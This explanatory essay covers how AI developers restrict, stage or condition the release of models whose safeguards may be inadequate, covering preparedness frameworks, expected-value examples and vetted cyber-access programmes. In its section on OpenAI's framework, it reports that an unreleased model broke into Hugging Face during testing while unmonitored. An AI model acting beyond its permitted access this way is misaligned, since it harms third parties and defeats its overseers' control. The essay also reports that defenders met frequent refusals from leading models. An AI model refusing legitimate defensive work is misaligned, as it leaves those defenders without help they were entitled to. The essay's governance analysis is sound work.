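# Conditional, staged and restricted release of AI models when the adequacy of their safeguards is in doubt

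## What are the choices between releasing a model and withholding it?

When an AI company finishes training a model, it has to decide who may use it. It can release the model fully, either by selling access to anyone who opens an account or by publishing the model's parameters for download (open weights). It can also withhold the model from everyone outside the company. For most models the choice is commercial. It becomes a safety question when a model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen, and a difficult one when the company has built safeguards but cannot yet show that they are good enough.

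When the adequacy of a model's safeguards is in doubt, the options between releasing and withholding it are restricted access, staged rollout and conditional approval. All three let some use begin while the doubt remains.

### Safeguards and capability thresholds

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance that a model causes severe harm. Some safeguards change the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, includes among these the filtering of training data and "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge the model has already learned. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards surround the model. They include classifiers (programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), identity checks, bans, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. All of these can fail. A user may find a jailbreak,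 which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Safeguards are adequate if they lower the risk enough to permit a given use of the model by a given group. Adequacy therefore depends on the group. A filter that a skilled attacker can beat in a week may be adequate for fifty security firms under contract but not for the public.

Strong safeguards require a lot of resources, so developers don't apply the strongest ones to everything. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its newest monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount it monitors. Developers usually set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of dangerous ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards.

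OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets such rules for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk. In biology, that means giving a person with only basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. In cybersecurity, it means automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

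A model reaches the Critical level if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, this means it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it must have them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

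### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI starts by testing the model's capabilities. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, it tests a version that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study.

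If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, report how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or "alternative deployment conditions". That last option allows for a release somewhere between full deployment and withholding. OpenAI also counts "trust-based access" and gradual deployment to wider groups as safeguards. A developer working under these rules can therefore meet the standard partly by limiting who can use the model, so restricted access does not necessarily mean that the safeguards fell short.

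OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

These rules date from April 2025. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, without giving a date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two causes: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra looked as if it might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by early December 2026, so the April 2025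 version is still the newest. It has published related documents, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May, covers its duties under Californian and European law and sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When releasing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections during research, internal use and external deployment.

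In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards meeting a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The post gives aims and test results but no threshold that the safeguards had to meet. One could still read it as the missing specification, since it describes protections against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

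### Is the standard too vague to fail?

The lack of a pass mark drew complaints from the start. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague". It argues that sufficiently minimising a risk is by definition both necessary and enough at any level of danger, so the phrase only restates the goal. The standard doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be, or what evidence would make it that sure. The thresholds are vague too. In biology, it is unclear whether a model counts as High when it enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or when it enables all of them. The commentary advises readers to expect OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants.

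OpenAI would presumably reply that the detail is in its requirements for individual safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company claimed to have introduced "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. For each safeguard, staff must choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold it has to meet. OpenAI's examples of such measures are how often hired attackers succeed for a given amount of resources, how long the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. This approach makes some sense, because no single number could cover both a filter and an identity check, and a number fixed in 2025 might have been useless against the attacks of 2026.

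Setting thresholds for each safeguard partly answers the criticism that the rules are "too vague to fail", because a safeguard can then fail the company's own test. But the rules do not state the thresholds, and OpenAI both sets them and judges whether they are met. It promises to publish its reasoning and information about safeguards for major releases, but it may redact this, and outsiders stress-test the safeguards only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The criticism therefore seems about right as a description of what outsiders can check, but it is probably too strong as a description of how OpenAI behaves, since the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections.

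People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later proposal by OpenAI that every developer should demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing a series of shared capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one yardstick developers could share. Measuring capability may help determine when safeguards are required, but it cannot determine how good they must be.

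### Three kinds of doubt

"We are not sure it is safe" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

A developer may not know whether the model has the dangerous ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI reported that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra. It had good test results and expert opinions, but no proof either way. In such cases OpenAI has treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. More testing can often remove this doubt, and here it took less than four weeks. By 1 September Astra had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath. Underestimating a model's abilities is risky. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist said this was because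 the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Another doubt is whether the safeguards hold against people who are trying to beat them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals. If attempts were independent, an attacker with eight tries would have a roughly even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers and account monitoring back up the refusals, so the refusal rate does not show how often an attack would get past all the safeguards. More testing would reduce the doubt but not remove it, because the tests cannot cover attacks that OpenAI does not know about.

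The remaining doubt is whether the world outside the company can absorb whatever misuse gets through. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that this specialised model, released to a few vetted customers in November 2026, helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The kernel is the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. OpenAI sent its maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, but somebody still has to review such patches, and the owners of many machines have to install them. Better refusals in OpenAI's model would not speed up this work, and until it is done, anyone who finds the same flaws by other means can use them.

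People disagree about how much misuse the outside world can withstand. AI Lab Watch, which is otherwise very critical, regards misuse in biology and cybersecurity as relatively low-stakes for models that a developer runs on its own servers. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse does, and that the developer can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for ordinary cybercrime but much less reassuring for a harm that arrives all at once, and OpenAI limits the framework's main categories to harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied.

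### Three middle paths

Restricted access means releasing a model, or some of its functions, only to vetted users, meaning people or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked and approved. The group can be large, but it need not grow over time, and its members' permission need not expire.

A staged rollout limits *how many* people have the model and *when*. The developer releases it to successively larger groups and decides before each enlargement whether to go ahead. The first group may be vetted users or a random 1% of subscribers. A release does not count as staged if the developer has fixed all the dates in advance and will keep to them whatever it observes.

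Conditional approval limits *how long* permission lasts. The permission could cover every user from the first day, but it lapses or narrows unless specified evidence arrives by a specified date. The European Union has approved some medicines on this principle since 2006. AI developers have not gone as far. In its rules for legal compliance, OpenAI commits to writing down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release "may no longer hold". This is only part of a conditional approval, because it sets no date and permission does not lapse by itself.

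A developer can combine the three, and in practice the first two often go together. The best-known early case was purely staged. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download the weights of each published version, so OpenAI could have stopped at any stage but could not have withdrawn a version it had already released. It also did not fully control the timetable, because two computer science graduates published their own model, as large as the full version, in August.

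By 2026 the leading developers were using such options for their strongest models, mostly by running them on their own servers, where they can widen or narrow access for each account. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying customers within days, while only a small group of testers received its most advanced cyber functions, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber went to selected members of a trusted access programme, and the programme's other approved customers were to get it over the following weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences, at a time when attacks that use AI were increasing.

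## When is a partial release better than waiting or releasing fully?

A developer that limits access to a model has to weigh the harm prevented against the benefit lost. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, first for land and later for investments and medicines, and their methods apply fairly well to AI.

An invented example will help. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model's safeguards are inadequate. Full release would bring a benefit of 100 (the unit doesn't matter) and, if the safeguards are inadequate, a harm of 1,000. Waiting is worth 0. Then:

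value of full release = 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −100

The developer should therefore wait rather than release fully. Full release breaks even at a 10% chance that the safeguards are inadequate, because the expected harm (0.1 × 1,000 = 100) then equals the benefit. To justify full release, the developer needs better safeguards or evidence that brings its estimate of that chance below 10%.

### What evidence is worth

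The value of information is the amount by which learning something before a decision improves the expected result. If the developer could find out for certain whether the safeguards were adequate, it would release in the 80% of cases where they were and hold back in the rest, for an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Without the information, its best choice is to wait, which is worth 0. Perfect information is therefore worth 80, which is the most any real test could be worth.

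Many tests are worth much less, and some are worth nothing. A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. For example, a test might either lower the developer's doubt from 20% to 15% or raise it to 40%. The developer would wait in both cases, so the test is worth nothing, even though the developer would know more afterwards.

Health economists do this calculation in money terms. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* examines a way to repair a bulging aorta from the inside, using a tube with openings for the side branches. Nobody had run a randomised trial of it. But few patients could benefit, so perfect information was worth only about £11 million in the UK, too little to justify a large, long trial. Most of the uncertainty was about deaths from the operation itself, and a trial with short follow-up, or even a good observational study, might have been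 enough to resolve it. An AI developer could similarly identify the unknown fact that the release depends on and look for the least expensive way to get evidence about it.

### Keeping the option to stop

Releasing a model to see what happens can have permanent consequences. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, or just option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the idea in its simplest form. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is permanent. The planner doesn't know the later benefits at first but learns them before the second decision.

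If the planner develops now, the later information is useless, because there is nothing left to decide. If the planner preserves the land, both choices remain open. An analyst who replaces the unknown benefits with their averages will miss the value of this freedom. Fisher admits that he has done so himself, along with generations of others. The missing amount is:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

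E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true, and the benefits are those of the second period. The planner picks the better option after learning the facts in the first term, but must pick before learning them in the second. The first term is never smaller, because knowing the facts cannot make the best available choice worse. This result does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

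If the developer is more confident, with a doubt of only 5%, full release is worth 100 − 50 = +50, so a developer that compared it only with never releasing would go ahead. But if the doubt would clear up within a month, with no loss from the delay, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 100 = 95. Waiting would then be the better choice, with an option value of 45.

Waiting usually causes some loss too. If the month's delay cut the benefit from 100 to 80, waiting would be worth 76, and the net gain over immediate release would fall to 26, although the information would be worth about as much as before. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning from the value of postponing, which Fisher treated as equivalent.

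Fisher states that postponement has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise finds nothing to gain by delay if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A developer that shelves a model and stops testing it has avoided the harm, but it will have no better basis for deciding next year.

### Can anyone still collect the evidence after approval?

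In Fisher's model the information arrives by itself, but in medicine someone has to run a study, and approving a treatment affects whether anyone will. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) addressed this problem in *Informing a decision framework*, written for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. They distinguish two options between approval and rejection. Under "approval with research", the treatment is generally available while the research continues, whereas under "only in research", patients can get it only as part of a suitable study.

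One reason to choose the stricter option for a promising treatment is that approval can hinder further research. Once NICE has approved a treatment, its manufacturer has little reason to pay for more research, and doctors are unlikely to think it ethical to assign some patients to go without it. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA* calls early adoption a "research killer" for these reasons.

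The 2012 report lists the necessary judgments as seven questions. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) shows how the answers lead to approval, rejection or one of the two options in between. The first question is whether the treatment is likely to be worth its cost, but a yes is not enough to decide on approval. The checklist also covers whether more research seems worthwhile, whether it can continue after approval, which costs are irrecoverable, and whether other uncertainties will resolve with time. The last two questions are whether the benefits of research exceed its costs and whether the benefits of approval exceed its costs.

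If a treatment looks worthwhile but approving it would stop the research, the health service has to weigh the benefit to today's patients against the loss to future ones. Restricting use to research can be right even if the research could continue after approval, if the irrecoverable costs are large enough. For example, a hospital that has bought a machine can't get the money back if NICE withdraws approval. Claxton and colleagues point out that many treatments also reduce overall health at first, once you count the care other patients lose to fund them, and make up for it only years later. If NICE withdraws approval before then, the health service may never make up those early losses.

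The opposite case matters more for AI. Claxton and colleagues accept that approval with research can be right even for a treatment that does not look cost-effective. The evidence must be obtainable only through widespread use, as with rare side effects, and must be worth more than the expected loss from using the treatment in the meantime.

For AI, the irreversible consequences of release include any severe misuse that has already happened and the spread of open weights. It is less clear than in medicine whether release helps or hinders the gathering of evidence. A company that runs a model on its own servers gets more data about misuse when more people use it, which favours early release. But its incentive to look hard for problems probably weakens once customers depend on the product, much as a drug manufacturer's does.

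### A staged rollout in numbers

The developer in the earlier example, with a doubt of 20%, could first release the model to a group that makes up 5% of eventual use. If the safeguards are inadequate, the developer detects this during the stage with probability d and stops the release. If it detects nothing, it releases the model to everyone else. This example assumes that benefit and harm are proportional to use and that there are no false alarms. The stage then brings a benefit of 5, and a harm of 50 if the safeguards are inadequate.

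With d = 0.8, there are three possible outcomes:

| What happens | Probability | Value if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are adequate, full release follows | 0.8 | 100 | +80 |
| Safeguards are inadequate, developer detects it and stops | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 5 − 50 = −45 | −7.2 |
| Safeguards are inadequate, developer misses it and releases fully | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 | −36 |

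The contributions add up to +36.8. That is better than waiting (0) and much better than releasing to everyone at once (−100). For any other value of d:

value of the plan = 80 − 0.2 × d × 45 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 900 = −100 + 171d

This is positive only if d is above 100/171, or about 0.585. With weaker detection, the developer should not start the stage.

Whether to widen the release after a clean stage is a slightly different question. By then the developer has seen no sign of trouble, and Bayes' rule gives the remaining doubt:

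chance of inadequacy after a clean stage = 0.2 × (1 − d) / [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8]

At d = 0.8 the doubt is 0.04/0.84, or about 4.8%, well below the 10% at which wider release breaks even. It reaches 10% when d is about 0.56.

The two break-even points differ because the stage itself brings a benefit of 5 and an expected harm of 0.2 × 50 = 10, for a net loss of 5. If d is 0.57, a developer that has already run a clean stage should widen the release, since that loss is in the past, but it would have done better not to run the stage at all. If d is below 0.56, even a clean result doesn't justify going further, so the developer takes the expected loss of 5 without learning anything it can use.

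The value of staging depends on d, and a small group won't necessarily produce a high one. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that the chance of seeing a harm equals the share of adoption, so 5% of use would give a d of 0.05. That assumption would rule out staging in the example here. If the first stage has a share x of use, the plan is worth −100 + 180 × d × (1 − x). When d equals x, the best first stage covers half of all use, and the plan is still worth −55. A staged rollout is worthwhile only if the early users reveal far more than their share of the problems, for instance because the developer watches them closely or because attackers rush to try a new model.

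A laboratory test with the same d would be better still because it harms nobody. At d = 0.8 it is worth −100 + 180 × 0.8 = 44, which is 7.2 more than the staged plan. So it makes sense to exhaust the laboratory tests first and keep the stage for failures they can't reproduce. Gans thinks these failures mostly depend on how people behave around the system, as much deliberate misuse does.

Economists disagree about whether the prospect of learning about a risky technology is a reason to adopt it faster or more slowly, largely because they differ on whether learning comes with time or requires use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt such a technology gradually if it learns about the dangers over time. Gans finds that the prospect of learning favours faster adoption if learning requires use and use is reversible. If use is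 irreversible, that prospect makes optimists more cautious, while pessimists may find it worth adopting a little in order to learn. Neither result applies directly to frontier models, because a company can usually close an account but can't reverse what the user has already done.

### Vetting the first group

Suppose instead that the first 5% are all vetted users, such as security firms under contract. They are very unlikely to cause severe harm, so harm during the stage is close to 0. But with no attackers among them, the developer learns little about whether its safeguards would stop an attack, so we assume that d falls to 0.1.

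The stage is worth about +5 in itself, since the vetted users get their benefit and do almost no harm. A clean result, however, barely changes the doubt:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 0.18/0.98 = 18.4%

This is well above 10%. Releasing to the other 95% at this point would bring a benefit of 95 and an expected harm of 0.184 × 950, or about 174.5, for a net loss of about 79.5. If the developer planned from the start to widen the release after a clean stage, the whole plan would be worth about −73.

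Restricted access can therefore be the right decision even when it is almost useless as a test. The developer should open the model to the vetted group, because +5 is better than 0, and then keep it there. The stage has zero value of information for the decision on wider release, since neither result would change that decision. Three months without an incident would be reassuring evidence about the vetted users, but the developer should not treat it as evidence that the public could have the model.

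The developer can get the missing evidence elsewhere. Suppose it also pays skilled attackers to work on the safeguards in a closed setting, which raises the combined d to 0.7 without adding harm. The doubt after a clean result is then 0.06/0.86, or 7%, so wider release becomes worthwhile. The plan is worth:

0.8 × 100 + 0.14 × 5 + 0.06 × (100 − 950) = 29.7

This plan is better than vetted access alone as long as the attackers' fees are less than 24.7. The vetted users provide a benefit and the attackers provide the information, and one group doesn't need to do both.

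### What the example leaves out

**Delay.** The example assumes that delay does no harm, so a staged rollout never does worse in it than immediate full release: it stops some bad releases, and postponing the good ones has no downside. With a doubt of 5% and a d of 0.1, the stage improves on immediate release by only about 4.3, so full release is better if the delay does more harm than that. In general, full release is better when the doubt is small, the stage would reveal little and people need the model soon. Delay may also reduce safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of when to pause development for safety research, takes into account that stronger models may make such research more productive and that knowledge about today's models loses value as capabilities advance. Learning early protects more of the development that follows, but less of what people learn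 will still apply to later models.

Some attackers who can't get this model will use another company's. If they would do half of the harm anyway, release adds only 500 to the harm, the level of doubt at which full release breaks even rises from 10% to 20%, and the value of full release goes from −100 to 0. One company can reasonably make this argument, but it is dangerous across an industry because every company can make it by pointing to the others. Models of adoption often leave out competition. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by the investor Tewari (2026), compares deploying AI inside a firm with piloting it or waiting, and omits strategic competition to keep the problem simple.

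The company that decides may also bear only part of the harm. If it kept the whole benefit and bore 400 of the 1,000 in harm, full release would be worth +20 to the company and −100 to society. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a developer that has similarly skewed incentives and may know more than its regulator. They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the technology can scale in each period and moves the cap as evidence comes in. This amounts to a staged rollout in which the regulator sets the maximum size of each stage. The result comes from a simplified setting in which the regulator can observe and enforce the cap, but it suggests that who decides matters as much as how large the stages are.

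**Harms that appear late.** Koh and Sanguanmoo note that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology. Suppose only 60% of failures show up during the stage, and the developer would catch 80% of those. Then d is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the doubt after a clean stage is about 11.5%, and wider release is no longer worthwhile. Adding users wouldn't help, but a longer stage might.

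**Extreme harms.** If inadequate safeguards would cause harm of more than 8,100 instead of 1,000, the open 5% stage isn't worth running even if d is 1, because the expected harm during the stage outweighs everything the developer could gain afterwards. The assumption that harm is proportional to use also becomes doubtful. If one person could use the model to make a pathogen, giving it to 5% of users may create much more than 5% of the danger of a full release.

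For harms on this scale, people disagree about whether to use expected value at all. One could argue that no ordinary benefit should offset a small chance of catastrophe, so a developer should keep that chance below a fixed ceiling. Others would reply that a ceiling ignores the people harmed by waiting. Expected value is also hard to apply because nobody may know the probabilities of catastrophic events, a problem the OECD raises about climate change. Waiting might still help by revealing them, but the developer would need precise estimates. With a harm of a million, full release breaks even at a doubt of 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to see what test could show whether the doubt should be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000.

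## What does vetting users settle, and what does it leave open?

Restricted access only works while the developer keeps control of the model. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, called this principle "structured access" in 2022. The developer runs the model on its own computers instead of publishing it, and people use it remotely, usually through an online service. The developer can then limit what users do with the model, and users can't remove the limits by altering it.

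The vetting programmes of 2026 add a check on the user, so a power company's security team and an anonymous subscriber can get different answers to the same question. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers one model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only members of Anthropic's trusted access programmes can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and biology.

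Developers vet users because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The person may want to repair the flaws or exploit them, and the code may belong to someone else. A filter that judges only the request therefore can't block attackers without also blocking legitimate programmers.

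### From application to removal

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still met frequent refusals from the leading models. In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defence, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks, such as penetration testing, in which a company has people break into its own systems to find weak points.

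Under the rules of November 2026, an individual who applies for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan. OpenAI requires the applicant to verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in, and it switches off password sign-in for the account. An organisation describes its business, its security skills and the defensive work it plans. OpenAI weighs these along with the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Only organisations can apply for Red, and a Red customer needs another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model.

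An approved customer may test only systems it owns or has explicit permission to test. It may not resell its access, build it into a product or pass it on to its own customers. OpenAI can check who a customer is far more easily than whether the customer has permission for a particular test. It has to rely on legal attestations and monitoring to check permission.

Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to enable it for particular staff or projects, and on most of OpenAI's products the user also switches it on for the task. This limits how many people can use the looser settings and how many requests run under them.

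The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. Blue removes the filters around a model but not the refusals trained into it. Red adds access to models that OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of these requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. Blue is therefore hardly more useful than the public version for this kind of work. By November, OpenAI was also keeping the standard safeguards on its stronger general models, including GPT-6 Astra, for Blue customers.

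Logging lets investigators reconstruct what a suspicious account did. Some business customers have "zero data retention", meaning the developer does not keep their requests. Daybreak approval doesn't include this, and a project that already has it must set up a separate safety process before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. An earlier version of the rules for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens safeguards for approved security professionals, was stricter and required members to leave data retention on. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI also made GPT-6 Cyber check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

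OpenAI has published much less about how customers lose access. Individual users lose it if they don't register a security key by the deadline. OpenAI also removed Blue users affected by a technical error in its verification process and invited them to reapply, without promising to readmit them. A rejected applicant can't retry or appeal, and support staff can't explain the result. Neither the troubleshooting page that describes this nor the main Daybreak help page lists the breaches that would end a customer's access.

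### Other developers' programmes

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software first. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for this work.

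Some observers suspected that the launch was marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary from April, found "elements of a publicity stunt" in it and compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release attracts attention, but thought the caution was justified here. He cited a test in which Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The result comes from Anthropic, but Willison, an independent software developer, also cited maintainers of Linux and other projects who were receiving large numbers of good AI-written security reports.

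By June Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved Glasswing's members into the most privileged of three new tiers in its Cyber Verification Program. Customers on any paid plan can apply to the program, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026) reports that by the end of November the newest model in the series, Mythos 5.2, was available to vetted organisations, including US public-sector security teams.

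Google's Fairwind Program, which started in September, gives governments, critical infrastructure operators and large technology platforms a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with a tool that finds and repairs flaws. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), a Google vice president for security, calls the head start this gives them an "adaptation window" and counts more than 650 partners. Each partner must limit access to its own cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing staff and protect the accounts with more than a password. Business Today reports that partners may not resell or share their access. It also reports that Google released its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, first to selected cybersecurity partners.

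In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences research, to selected companies. Researchers were warning at the time that models trained on biological data could help design dangerous pathogens. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. At first only US organisations could apply, but OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

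A biology company can't prove a good purpose by showing that it owns the system under test, so OpenAI looks harder at the institution. In *Request access*, the form for the research preview, OpenAI asks for research with a clear public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for safety. The person who submits the form must pass a government ID check. These requirements make sense if the main worry is that one scientist at a respectable laboratory will misuse the model, because a check on the laboratory's name would miss that person.

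| Programme | Who gets in | What it unlocks | Removals and misuse in the developer's posts and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations that OpenAI approves | Fewer refusals on some general models | Some individual users removed after OpenAI's own error; no numbers |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on stronger general models | No numbers |
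| Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations in April 2026 and about 150 more from June | Claude Mythos Preview | Number of flaws found, but none for removals or misuse |
| Fairwind | More than 650 governments, infrastructure operators and other partners | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with a repair tool | No numbers |
| GPT-Rosalind | Research organisations with suitable governance and security | A specialised biology model | No numbers |

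### How much safer is a vetted group?

Vetting reduces the number of likely attackers. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them intend harm. If the checks catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest applicants, the developer admits 9,405 honest users and 10 attackers. The share of attackers falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

The danger may not fall as much as the headcount. The ten who get through are probably the most capable of the hundred, since they managed to obtain a false identity or set up a convincing company. They also receive a more permissive model than the public does. If each attacker makes one advanced request, and the completion rates from OpenAI's test apply, the number of requests that succeed is:

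- permissive model for everyone: 100 × 95% = 95
- permissive model for vetted users only: 10 × 95% = 9.5
- ordinary model for everyone: 100 × 1.5% = 1.5

Vetting prevents nine-tenths of the successful requests attackers would make if everyone had the permissive model. But the attackers who pass vetting would still make 9.5 successful requests, more than the 1.5 that all 100 attackers would make with the ordinary model. To bring the total down to 1.5, the checks would have to catch about 98.4% of attackers.

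This comparison underrates vetting in some ways. Real attackers would use jailbreaks on the ordinary model and try again when it refused, so 1.5% understates what they could get from it. A user who has shown identification also has more to fear from an investigation. Still, the example suggests that checks should become stricter as safeguards become looser. OpenAI follows this pattern by requiring stronger verification for Red than for Blue and a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

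### A clean record tells little about the public

In the earlier example, release to a vetted first group left the developer almost as doubtful about a wider release as before, because the group contained no attackers. In practice, vetted users also often work under different safeguards from everyone else. If no Red customer misuses GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI learns something about its customers but almost nothing about whether the filters on the public version would stop a criminal, because those customers were not using the filters.

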